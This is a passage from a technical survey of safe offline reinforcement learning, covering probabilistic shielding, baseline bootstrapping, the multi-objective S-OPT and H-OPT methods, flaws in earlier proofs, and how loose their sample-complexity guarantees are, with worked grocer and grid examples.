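Keeping the first baseline as the reference therefore stops the drift. It also prevents an early mistake from carrying over, since every later candidate has to pass against the original policy. But the organisation can lose improvements it has already made. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Sensitivity ended at 0.749 with the first model as the reference, compared with 0.799 when each proposal had to pass against every model approved so far.

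Feng and colleagues favor this stricter comparison, together with a budget for errors. In the simulations, they capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 per window of 15 rounds. This slowed progress when every proposal was a large improvement. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.753, compared with 0.771 when proposals were compared only with the latest model. They concede that no automatic procedure of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit, and suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years. They had fresh patient data in every round, whereas an organisation with only old records would need an off-policy estimate for each comparison.

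If the number of updates is known, a simpler budget divides the total slack and δ equally among them. For ten updates, a slack of 0.002 and δ = 0.005 per update keep the total slack at 0.02 and the total δ at 0.05. With the normal approximation, the smaller δ alone requires about 2.5 times as many records for the same margin of error.

### A fixed safety requirement with a relative reward guarantee

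*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, combines a fixed limit on danger with a relative guarantee on reward. The user lists the unsafe states and the target states, and must know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The method then computes an interval around each estimated transition probability, with the margin

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N(s,a)}},$$

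where δ_T is the failure probability δ divided by the number of possible transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true values. They can be wide. One test environment had 50 states with four actions each. If every action can lead to four states, there are 800 transitions, and with δ = 0.1 even a hundred observations of an action leave a margin of 0.22.

Next, the method assumes the most dangerous probabilities within the intervals. For each action, it computes the chance that the agent will enter an unsafe state before reaching a target, or never reach a target, if it acts as safely as possible from then on. The *shield* blocks an action if this chance is at or above a threshold θ (theta). The method removes the blocked actions from the baseline and spreads their probability equally over the others. Baseline bootstrapping then improves on this shielded baseline,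 so the reward guarantee is relative to the shielded baseline rather than the policy that the organisation uses. If the shield blocks a risky but profitable action, the final policy may earn less than the existing one.

The safety theorem applies to single actions. With high probability, every action that the shield allows leaves open some continuation whose chance of failure is at most θ. The policy need not follow that continuation. To keep the computation manageable, the shield also does not count risks that the agent has already taken. Suppose that at every step an agent can take either a safe path or a shortcut with a 10 percent chance of falling into a hole. With θ = 0.2, the shield can allow every shortcut, but an agent that takes ten of them has a 65 percent chance of falling into a hole. θ therefore does not cap the chance of failure for the policy as a whole. The theorem also assumes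 that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. Where none does, the method allows the least dangerous action and any that are nearly as safe.

The four simulated environments ranged from a 26-state model of a boat near a waterfall to a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states. The threshold was 0.01 for Pac-Man and 0.2 for the others. The intervals used δ = 0.1, and each experiment had 1,000 runs. The shield generally raised both the average return and the average of the ten worst runs when datasets were small, but made little difference when they were large. The difference was greatest in Pac-Man, where the average return of the ten worst runs with the shield was higher than the average across all runs without it, at every dataset size.

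The evidence on safety is less direct. Only unsafe states had negative rewards, so the team treated a negative return as a sign of danger. The average return with the shield stayed above zero in three of the four environments, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the chance of an unsafe outcome is below θ. On a frozen lake with holes, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The baselines were also poor. They acted randomly half the time in three environments and 95 percent of the time in the waterfall one, so a shield would probably improve a careful existing policy less.

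In some environments, the shielded baseline got worse as the dataset grew. The intervals narrowed, so more actions passed the same θ, including some that the shield had rightly blocked before. The team had chosen thresholds that suited small datasets and used them for all sizes. The risk that a fixed θ allows in practice therefore depends on the size of the dataset.

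## Changing the policy only where the data suffice

The shielding method gets its reward guarantee from baseline bootstrapping, which keeps the existing policy wherever there is too little data to justify a change. Baseline bootstrapping has a strict version and a softer one, both of which protect a single return. Satija and colleagues build on the softer version in their method for several rewards and costs.

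### Copying the baseline for rare actions

Laroche and colleagues treat a state-action pair as uncertain if its count N(s, a) in the data is below a threshold N∧, which the user chooses. For every uncertain pair, the new policy copies the baseline:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) \quad \text{if } N(s,a) < N_\wedge.$$

The rest of the probability in that state goes to the well-observed action with the highest estimated *value*, which is the expected return from taking the action now and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the grocer orders one crate with probability 0.5, two with 0.4 and three with 0.1, and only the three-crate orders are rare in the data. The new policy still orders three crates 10 percent of the time, but it can move the other 90 percent to whichever smaller order has the higher estimated value. If two-crate orders were also rare, the policy could not change, because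 one-crate orders would have to keep their probability of 0.5.

The value of tonight's order depends on what the grocer orders tomorrow, so the method computes the new policy's values in the estimated model, redistributes the probability again, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues prove that the result is the best policy in the estimated model among those that copy the baseline for uncertain pairs. They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any loss relative to the baseline in the real environment is within a bound that shrinks as the threshold rises.

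An earlier bound by Petrik and colleagues needed enough observations of every state-action pair, so a single rare pair could make it useless. The bound would have been trivial in all of the experiments by Laroche and colleagues. With bootstrapping, the user chooses the threshold instead of the dataset determining it. A higher threshold gives a stronger guarantee but leaves less room for improvement. The experiments in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* use thresholds of only 3 or 7 observations, far fewer than an informative guarantee would need.

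Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser rule, under which the new policy may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. The grocer could then drop an order that went badly both times she tried it. This rule has no guarantee, since the order may just have been unlucky, but in their experiments it was safer than the strict rule and usually performed better.

### A budget for uncertain changes

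The strict rule is all or nothing. With a threshold of 10, an action with 9 observations can't change at all, while one with 10 can change completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget ε for each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon.$$

Here e(s, a) is an upper bound on the estimation error for the state-action pair (s, a). It is proportional to 1/√N(s, a), so quadrupling the number of observations halves it. Moving probability p from action a to action a′ uses p × [e(s, a) + e(s, a′)] of the budget, so the policy can shift a lot of probability between well-observed actions, but only a little when either action has few observations.

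The strict rule is the special case in which the error is infinite for rare state-action pairs and ε/2 for all others. The absolute changes to the action probabilities in a state add up to at most 2, so any redistribution among the well-observed actions fits the budget, but any change to a rare action exceeds it.

Finding the best policy within the budget is a linear program in each state, which standard software can solve. Nadjahi and colleagues also give a faster approximation, which moves probability from the action with the lowest value to the action with the largest gain per unit of error. In tests on random environments with 50 states and a strong baseline, the approximation beat the strict version both on average and in its worst 1 percent of runs.

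They then tried the soft method on a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously. Because no state recurs exactly, they used a neural network and estimated the counts from the distance to recorded states. Over 300 training runs, the soft method again did better than the strict one, but neither has a guarantee here. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note that existing guarantees largely concern offline learning with tables of states and actions. Their own theory covers learned representations, but it requires a system that improves by acting in its environment, so it doesn't apply when an organisation has only old records.

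### S-OPT, the program for several objectives

Satija and colleagues add one constraint per objective to the soft version. The constraint uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the baseline's average behavior in the same state:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_k(s,a) = Q_k^{\pi_b}(s,a) - V_k^{\pi_b}(s).$$

Q is the expected return for objective k if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the baseline, and V is the expected return if it follows the baseline from the start. Their program, S-OPT, solves the following problem in every state, with hats for quantities in the estimated model:

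$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)} \quad & \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_k \lambda_k\, \hat{Q}^{\pi}_k(s,a)\\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon,\\
& \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_k(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every objective } k.
\end{aligned}$$

The user sets the weights λ. The values in the first line are those of the current policy, so the method recomputes them in every round, but the advantages are always relative to the baseline. The baseline meets every constraint because it changes nothing and its average advantage is exactly zero.

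Suppose the grocer picks one of three dairies each evening, and the choice has no effect on later days. The reward is her profit in hundreds of euros, and the cost is spoiled milk in litres. The budget is ε = 0.1. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Dairy A | Dairy B | Dairy C | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | | |
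| Estimated cost | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | | |
| Error e | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | | |
| Baseline policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.320 | 0.210 |
| Soft version, reward only | 0.509 | 0.300 | 0.191 | 1.502 | 0.246 |
| S-OPT | 0.383 | 0.474 | 0.143 | 1.477 | 0.210 |

If only profit counts, the best use of the budget is to move orders from A to C. Each unit of probability moved adds 2.0 to profit and uses 1.1 of the budget, a ratio of 1.82. The ratio is 1.33 for a move from A to B or from B to C. The budget allows a move of 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.091, which raises the cost by 0.091 × 0.4 ≈ 0.036.

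S-OPT with the same weights must keep the cost at or below 0.21. Let x be the probability moved from A to B and y the probability moved from A to C. The cost changes by −0.1x + 0.4y, so x must be at least 4y. The budget requires 0.3x + 1.1y ≤ 0.1. With x = 4y this becomes 2.3y ≤ 0.1, so y ≈ 0.043 and x ≈ 0.174. The reward rises by 0.4 × 0.174 + 2.0 × 0.043 ≈ 0.157. The grocer keeps about 86 percent of the gain and, according to the estimates, wastes no more milk than before.

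The strict rule would do even better here. If C is the only rare dairy, the strict policy orders from B 90 percent of the time and from C 10 percent, for a reward of 1.56 and a cost of 0.15. The soft rule can't make this change with ε = 0.1, because moving all of A's orders to B would use 0.18 of its budget. But the cost falls only because B's milk happens to keep well. The strict rule has no constraint on waste, so it would have raised the waste if B's milk spoiled faster than A's.

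### Why one objective needs no extra constraint

With a single return, the advantage constraint seems superfluous. The baseline is within the budget, so the policy with the highest estimated value must score at least as high as the baseline. In the first round, when the values are still those of the baseline, this means

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat{Q}^{\pi_b}(s,a) \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\,\hat{Q}^{\pi_b}(s,a) = \hat{V}^{\pi_b}(s),$$

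which is the advantage constraint.

With several objectives, the same argument only shows that the *weighted sum* of the average advantages is at least zero. In the example with a weight of 1 on profit and 0 on waste, the reward advantage is 0.182 and the cost advantage, treating cost as a negative reward, is −0.036. Choosing a suitable weight on waste doesn't solve the problem neatly. Below a weight of about 0.70, the optimiser moves orders from A to C and waste rises by 0.036. Above that threshold, it moves them from A to B and waste falls by 0.033. The S-OPT policy is one of the optimal policies only when the weight is exactly at the threshold.

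### From the constraints to a guarantee

The constraints apply to single states, while the joint guarantee is about total returns. A standard result called the *performance difference lemma* connects the two:

$$J_k(\pi) - J_k(\pi_b) = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\mathrm{Adv}_k(s,a),
\qquad d^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

The term d^π(s) is the discounted number of times the new policy visits state s. To see why the lemma holds, suppose the grocer follows the new policy for t days and then goes back to the baseline for good. If she switches back one day later, only that day's order and its consequences change, so the return changes by γ^t times the expected advantage of that order. Starting from t = 0, where she follows the baseline throughout, we can keep delaying the switch by a day until she follows the new policy throughout. The sum of these changes is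 the full difference in return between the two policies.

In the estimated model, the new policy is no worse than the baseline on any objective, because the visit counts can't be negative and S-OPT makes every inner sum at least zero.

For the real environment, apply the lemma again with the real visit counts d* and the real values Q*. The baseline's average advantage is zero, so the inner sum equals the sum of [π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)] Q*(s, a) over the actions. Splitting the real value into its estimate and an error gives

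$$J_k(\pi) - J_k(\pi_b) = \sum_s d^{*}(s) \sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big]\Big[\hat{Q}_k(s,a) + \big(Q^{*}_k(s,a) - \hat{Q}_k(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

All values here are those of the baseline. The part with the estimate is at least zero in every state because of the advantage constraint. If the error for each pair is at most e(s, a) V_max, where V_max is the largest possible return in absolute terms, the soft constraint keeps the other part above −ε V_max in every state. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

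$$J_k(\pi) - J_k(\pi_b) \ge -\frac{\epsilon\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Satija and colleagues state this bound for all objectives at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Its right-hand side, the slack ζ, can be large. In the proof, the advantage constraints prevent the optimiser from accepting an estimated loss on one objective to gain on another, and the budget limits the damage from wrong estimates.

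### What a ban on losses in every state rules out

The proof needs the advantage constraint to hold in each state separately because nobody knows the real visit counts. If the term for every state is non-negative, the sum is non-negative whatever the counts are. S-OPT therefore can't accept a higher cost in one state in return for a lower cost in another.

Suppose the grocer could make the reward-only change from the example whenever her cold room is empty, which raises waste by 0.036 litres, and another change whenever it is full, which reduces waste by 0.05 litres. If both situations are equally common, the two changes together reduce waste, and she earns more than she would under S-OPT, which rules out the first change. But that restriction protects her if the cold room turns out to be full on fewer than about 73 evenings for every 100 when it is empty, because the two changes together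 would then raise her waste. A constraint on the total return would permit such trades, but the proof would then also have to bound the error in the visit counts.

The constraints also exclude some plans whose changes help only when made together. Suppose the baseline throws away leftover milk on Saturdays, so ordering an extra crate on Fridays has a negative advantage. A policy that orders the extra crate and sells the leftovers at a discount on Saturday might earn more overall. But the advantage of the Friday order is calculated using the baseline's Saturday behavior, so the constraint blocks the order unless other changes on Friday make up for it. Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a non-negative advantage everywhere is a strong condition that leads to conservative policies.

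### A gap in the earlier proof

The soft method for a single return has no explicit advantage constraint, and in the first round it doesn't need one. From the second round on, it uses the values of the latest policy instead of the baseline's, so it may well produce a policy like the Friday and Saturday plan. Such a policy is still an improvement in the estimated model, but the proof above no longer applies to it.

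Nadjahi and colleagues knew this and proved a second theorem for the repeated version. It assumes that there is a constant κ smaller than 1/γ such that, for every state and action,

$$\sum_{s',a'} e(s',a')\,\pi_b(a' \mid s')\,P(s' \mid s,a) \le \kappa\, e(s,a).$$

The average error at the next step is at most κ times the error at the current step. With γ = 0.95, this error may grow by about 5 percent per step.

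*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption is false in general. Its counterexample is a state with a single action that leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the data contain 100 visits to the first state and n is 4, each final state has about 25 visits. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so the error at the next step is about twice the current one. For any dataset, the next error is at least √n times the current one, so two final states are enough to break the assumption when γ is above about 0.71.

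The counterexample is artificial, but the problem seems to be common. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random 50-state environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset for which the assumption held everywhere. By then other researchers, including Simão and colleagues in their work on estimated baselines, had repeated the claim that the soft method is provably safe.

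The repeated version lacks a proof, but that doesn't make it dangerous. Nadjahi and colleagues also tested a version that stops after one round and therefore has the required advantage property. It was no safer in practice, and it performed worse on large datasets.

Scholl and colleagues repair the method by adding an advantage constraint, much as S-OPT does. In two test environments with 10,000 runs each, the repaired method did slightly worse than the original soft method, and both did better than the strict method. The best performer in the family was a variant without a guarantee, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget.

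S-OPT imposes its advantage constraints in every round, so it has the property the repeated soft method lacks and does not need the failed assumption. But Scholl and colleagues, who do not discuss S-OPT, make a second correction that affects it too. The proof requires each pair's estimated value to be within e(s, a) V_max of its real value. Nadjahi and colleagues derived this from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent observations. A value from the estimated model is not such an average, because it combines frequencies from many states, some of which the baseline may rarely have visited. Scholl and colleagues write that they do not know how to apply the inequality to such a value.

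They therefore measure advantages by averaging the returns that actually followed each pair in the records. If these returns are independent, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and the loss is at most ε G_max/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max bounds any single return rather than the expected one.

S-OPT computes its advantages in the estimated model, and Satija and colleagues take their theorem directly from Nadjahi and colleagues. So the explicit constraints fix the first flaw but leave the second, which is an unproved step. Nobody in this exchange gives an example in which S-OPT breaks its bound because of that step. For choices without later effects, such as the grocer's choice of dairy, this gap in the proof disappears because the estimated value is the average recorded reward.

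For longer problems, one could compute the advantages for every objective from recorded returns and divide δ among the objectives. The baseline would still meet all the constraints. If the same state occurs twice in one trajectory, only one of the two returns should count, because they share most of their later rewards and so are not independent.

### Failures and improvements on random grids

The grid experiments of Satija and colleagues measure how often the methods fail, independently of the proof. Each cell of a grid is a pit with probability 0.3. Moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it is. The first objective gives 1,000 points for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. The second gives −1 for every action taken in a pit. The baselines mix the optimal policy with random moves, with a weight of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 on the optimal policy. These four weights and three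 choices of weights for the objectives make 12 combinations, so each method produced 1,200 policies on the 100 grids for every dataset size. The datasets had 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 trajectories, and δ was 0.1.

The team compared four methods. Two have no guarantee. One of these maximises the weighted sum, and the other does the same under the advantage constraints but without a budget for uncertain changes. The other two methods are S-OPT and H-OPT, and H-OPT tests a candidate policy on held-out data. The team counted any loss on either objective as a failure, a stricter criterion than the theorem's, which allows some loss.

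| Method | Failure rate with few trajectories | Failure rate with many trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | high | high |
| Weighted sum with advantage constraints | high | lower |
| S-OPT | below 10 percent | below 10 percent |
| H-OPT | below 10 percent | below 10 percent |

S-OPT differs from the second method only in its budget, so comparing them shows the budget's effect when data are scarce. On one grid examined more closely, the second method failed more often when the baseline was good, because a good baseline is harder to match on both objectives.

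Both S-OPT and H-OPT improved the weighted return more as the datasets grew. S-OPT failed more often with ε = 1 than with ε = 0.1, as expected with a looser budget. When the team tuned both methods' settings for each combination, S-OPT gained more than H-OPT from the same amount of data, and its failure rate stayed below 10 percent. The weighted sum with advantage constraints was unsafe by itself, but using it to generate candidates for H-OPT led to larger improvements than using the plain weighted sum, with failures below the limit.

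The tuned results probably overstate how well both methods would perform in practice. To choose the settings, the team ran every option on one random grid, discarded those that did worse than the baseline, and kept the one with the largest improvement. This requires knowing the true returns on that grid, whereas a hospital or a grocer would have to choose ε from the same records that it uses for learning. The failure rate also stayed below the limit with fixed settings, which avoid this problem.

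In the tests with extra kinds of pits, which used ten random grids and put all the weight on reaching the goal, both S-OPT and H-OPT tended to fall back on the baseline with more than 17 objectives. A likely cause is the number of constraints. With four actions, a policy has only three probabilities to adjust in each state, and every objective rules out half of the possible directions of change. If the constraints pointed in independent random directions, some change would satisfy all of them 100 percent of the time with two objectives, 69 percent with five, and only 0.2 percent with 17. The constraints in the grids are probably related, since an agent that reaches the goal sooner tends to step into fewer pits of every kind, which may be why S-OPT could still find improvements with as many as 17 objectives. Larger error terms can't explain the return to the baseline, because the bound on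 the reward errors grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of objectives, and the uncertainty about transitions dominates it.

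## How large a loss the bootstrapping guarantee still allows

The theorem for S-OPT allows a loss of up to ε v_max/(1 − γ) on each objective, where ε is the budget for uncertain changes and v_max is the largest possible absolute return. The grids of Satija and colleagues have γ = 0.99, so the bound is 100 ε v_max. Since all returns lie between −v_max and v_max, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 2 v_max, and the bound is tighter than this limit only if ε is below 0.02.

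The main experiments used budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. The last column of the table shows how much probability S-OPT may move between two actions with 1,000 observations each, using the team's error bound with δ = 0.1. The largest dataset has at most 400,000 transitions, which is 1,000 per state-action pair if they are split evenly over 100 states with four actions each.

| Budget ε | Largest loss the bound allows | Probability that may move |
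|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 v_max | 0.13 percent |
| 0.01 | 1 v_max | 1.3 percent |
| 0.1 | 10 v_max | 13 percent |
| 1.0 | 100 v_max | all of it |

A budget of 0.01 is below 0.02, but the bound still doesn't rule out any possible loss in the return for pits. That return is never positive, so two policies can differ on it by at most v_max, which is exactly the loss the bound allows. Ruling out a loss above a tenth of v_max requires a budget of 0.001, which hardly lets the policy change. The team tuned ε over values up to 5.0, where the bound is 500 v_max.

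### Billions of observations for the strict version

The strict version of baseline bootstrapping changes the policy only for state-action pairs with at least N observations. Its loss is at most

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}},$$

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. (The full theorem also subtracts the estimated gain, which is at most 2 V_max.) Solving for N, with 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and an allowed loss of 0.1 V_max, gives

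$$N = 32\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{\zeta}\right)^{2}\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta} = 32 \times 100 \times 10{,}000 \times 78.3 \approx 2.5 \text{ billion}.$$

Every pair whose probability the method changes freely needs that many observations. Even if all 400,000 transitions in the largest grid dataset came from a single pair, that pair would need about 6,000 times as many. With a threshold of 1,000 observations, the bound allows a loss of 158 V_max. The bound starts to be informative only at 2 V_max, which takes about 6.3 million observations per pair.

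### Why the bound is so loose

The logarithm, 78.3, is the sum of three parts. The failure probability accounts for 3.0 and the 400 state-action pairs for 6.0, because the proof requires the estimates for all pairs to be accurate at once, including those for states that the new policy never visits. The remaining 69.3 comes from the term 2^|S|. The proof assumes that any action could lead to any of the 100 states, so it bounds the error for each of the 2^100 possible sets of next states. In the grids, an action can lead to at most two states, because it either moves the agent to one particular neighbouring cell or leaves it where it is.

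The proof also assumes that each error replaces the best possible future with the worst. But in a grid, a wrong estimate usually replaces one cell with a neighboring cell, which often has a similar value.

The largest factor is the squared horizon, which is 10,000. An estimation error can do damage at every step, and the proof assumes the damage always goes in the same direction, so the possible loss grows with the horizon of 100 steps. Errors shrink only with the square root of the number of observations, so offsetting a hundredfold larger loss takes 10,000 times as much data. With γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99, the same calculation gives 25 million observations rather than 2.5 billion.

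The factor of 32 is also somewhat loose. The version of the proof in *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) bounds the model's error separately for the new policy and the baseline, then adds the two bounds. But the two policies act alike wherever data are scarce, so part of the error should cancel when they are compared. A proof that counted only one of the two errors would need a quarter of the data.

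### A test of the guarantees

Scholl and colleagues tested how useful such guarantees are in a small simulation of a boat on a river, with 25 positions and five actions. The reward rises towards a waterfall, and a boat that goes over it has to start again. With γ = 0.95, the baseline had a return of 29.5, compared with 20.7 for acting at random and 43.1 for the best policy.

They chose an allowed loss of 8, which guarantees a return of at least 21.5, barely better than acting at random. Even with this loose guarantee, they left out the strict version because they calculated that it needs about 1.8 million observations per state-action pair (the formula with their stated values gives about 2.1 million). It would have returned the baseline unless the records contained far more than 10 million steps.

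They tested their repaired soft method, which avoids the 2^|S| term by estimating advantages from recorded returns. In the 100-state example, with an allowed loss of a tenth of the largest return, it would still need about 72 million observations of each of two actions to switch completely from one to the other. One variant used Hoeffding's inequality, and another used a bound by Maurer and Pontil that is tighter when the recorded returns vary little. The third candidate, DUIPI, estimates the variance of each action's value and penalizes uncertain actions. The table shows the average return in the worst 1 percent of 10,000 runs.

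| Recorded steps | Soft method, Hoeffding | Soft method, Maurer and Pontil | DUIPI | Minimum promised by DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The bounds held in every run, although the settings allowed them to fail in 1 percent of runs. Scholl and colleagues think this suggests the bounds may be too loose, and the soft method's results are consistent with this. Even its worst runs averaged slightly more than the baseline, while the theorem allowed a loss of 8. However, the theorem requires independent returns, and each record was a single long trajectory whose overlapping returns are probably not independent.

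DUIPI did far better with 500,000 steps or more, and its guaranteed minimum was then close to its actual performance. Half a million steps is a lot for a problem with 125 state-action pairs, and with 50,000 or fewer, DUIPI just returned the baseline without its random moves. The guaranteed minimum is also only approximate, because DUIPI assumes that the values follow a normal distribution, ignores correlations between them and uses a linear approximation to track how errors spread.

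A smaller allowed loss lowered the soft method's result more than a smaller failure probability did. Halving ε raised the guaranteed return to 25.5 but lowered the Hoeffding variant's result with a million steps from 32.1 to 30.9. Setting δ to 0.001 lowered it only to 31.9, because δ appears inside a logarithm.

### Fewer possible next states

Wienhöft and colleagues attack the 2^|S| term. They replace each random transition with a chain of yes-or-no questions. Suppose an action leads to state A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. The first question is whether the next state is A, which has probability 0.5. If not, the second is whether it is B, which now has probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The extra steps carry no reward and no discount, so every policy keeps its return. Each question has only two possible answers, so 2^|S| becomes 2², at the price of more states to cover in the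 proof. The logarithm becomes

$$\ln\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}.$$

This chain is used only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same while the bound improves. In the 100-state example, the requirement falls from 2.5 billion observations per pair to 524 million. The reduction is larger with more states, because the old requirement grows almost in proportion to the number of states and the new one grows only with its logarithm. With 10,000 states, the old bound would require about 222 billion observations per pair and the new one about 820 million.

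A second bound by Wienhöft and colleagues is tighter still. It calculates the uncertainty about each yes-or-no probability directly from a beta distribution, but this requires the Bayesian assumption of a uniform prior. For an easier example with γ = 0.95 and 100 states, Wienhöft and colleagues report that a useful guarantee would still take more than 10 million observations per pair, which they call infeasible in practice.

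Their experiments therefore used the new bounds to choose a lower threshold. They picked a threshold for the strict method by hand, calculated the loss it allows, and then found the lower threshold at which the new bounds allow the same loss. On a 25-state grid, the policy began to improve with about half as much data, although the guarantee was no more informative than before.

### Pooling observations

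*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, from July 2025, builds on these bounds by using knowledge about the environment. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell, so each slip is evidence about all of them. The user has to know which probabilities are equal, but not what they are. The method then adds up the observations of all matching state-action pairs and compares the total with the threshold.

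In 1,024 runs per setting, pooling cut the data needed on a 25-state grid and in a rock-paper-scissors game by a factor of more than 100. Another step removed actions that can't be optimal whatever the probabilities are, because even their best outcome is worse than what the agent can secure in the worst case. This step needs no records, and in some environments it improved data efficiency by a factor of about 100.

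The thresholds were 200 and 1,000 observations, again far below what a useful guarantee requires. In the rock-paper-scissors game, the agent plays 20 rounds and gets 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The guarantee allowed a loss of 41.36 points with the lower threshold and 19.09 with the higher one. Over 20 rounds, no two policies can differ by more than 40 points, and here the limit is only about 4, because the simulated opponent is nearly random and the expected score per round lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

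In three of the five environments, the worst runs fell below the baseline. Pooling made the drop larger because it lets one wrong estimate affect many state-action pairs. Raising the threshold in the rock-paper-scissors game reduced the problem. The team points out that all these losses stayed within the allowed loss, but no policy could have exceeded that limit in the rock-paper-scissors game.

Pooling would not help in Satija and colleagues' grids, because each state-action pair has its own random probability of a successful move. The table compares the requirements for a grid of that size, including a hypothetical version in which all pairs share one probability.

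| What the bound assumes | Logarithm | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any action may lead to any state | 78.3 | 2.5 billion per pair |
| The same, with yes-or-no questions | 16.4 | 524 million per pair |
| Every action has at most two known outcomes | 10.4 | 332 million per pair |
| All pairs also share one unknown probability | 4.4 | 140 million in total |

Even in the last row, the largest dataset would be 350 times too small. Better knowledge of the transitions reduces only the logarithm and the number of separate counts. The squared horizon and the accuracy requirement do not change, and together with the factor of 32 they multiply the logarithm by 32 million.

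### What a low failure rate can support

With a budget of 0.1, the theorem would still hold if S-OPT did worse than the baseline on every random grid, so it does not explain S-OPT's low failure rate on those grids. The evidence for safety comes from the simulation, so it covers only environments, baselines and datasets like the simulated ones.

For those, the evidence can be strong. If 10,000 independent runs contain no violation, the true violation rate is below 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. Scholl and colleagues have that much evidence for one river and one baseline, but it is only weak evidence about a different river. The 100 random grids are more varied, but they give a less precise estimate. Their failure rate is also an average across grids, while the joint guarantee is supposed to hold in each environment separately. An average of 6 percent could mean that a method never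 fails on 90 grids and fails 60 percent of the time on the other ten.

Failures on the grids also became more common when the budget was looser or absent, so it makes sense to tune ε, as researchers already do. In a separate comparison of performance, Scholl and colleagues set δ to 1 for the soft methods, which removes any guarantee, and searched for the ε that worked best.

A grocer who doesn't know the true returns could try different budgets in a simulator built from her records, but the simulator would repeat the records' mistakes about rarely ordered quantities, which are the mistakes the budget is meant to guard against. She could check the finished policy more directly by estimating its takings and waste from records the method has not used.

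## Testing a candidate policy on held-out data

High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), the 2015 method of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, gets its guarantee from a final test instead of from restrictions on learning. The organisation splits its records into two parts and uses any learning method on the training part to produce a candidate policy. It then estimates the candidate's return from the held-out part by importance sampling, subtracts a margin of error, and adopts the candidate only if the result reaches the required return.

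Thomas and colleagues train on one fifth of the trajectories and test the candidate policy on the rest. Their search for a candidate takes the test into account by predicting from the training data which policies would pass. These predictions tend to be optimistic, so the general Seldonian algorithm of Thomas and colleagues doubles the margin during the search but not in the test.

### Several objectives

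Satija and colleagues extend HCPI to several objectives and call the result H-OPT:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi} \quad & \mathrm{IS}_{\lambda}(D_{\text{train}}, \pi)\\
\text{subject to} \quad & \mathrm{IS}_k(D_{\text{test}}, \pi) - \mathrm{CI}_k(D_{\text{test}}, \delta/d) \ge \mu_k \quad \text{for every objective } k.
\end{aligned}$$

IS_k is the importance-sampling estimate of the return for objective k, and IS_λ is the estimate of the weighted sum. CI_k is the margin of error, and μ_k is the baseline's average return in the records. Each of the d objectives gets an equal share of the failure probability δ.

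Taken literally, the formula searches all policies for one that passes on the held-out data, and with enough policies some will pass by luck. In practice, Satija and colleagues learn one policy π_t from the training data and mix it with the baseline:

$$\pi_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_t + \alpha\,\pi_b, \qquad \alpha = 0,\ 0.1,\ \dots,\ 0.9.$$

They test these ten mixtures and return the best one that passes, or the baseline if none does.

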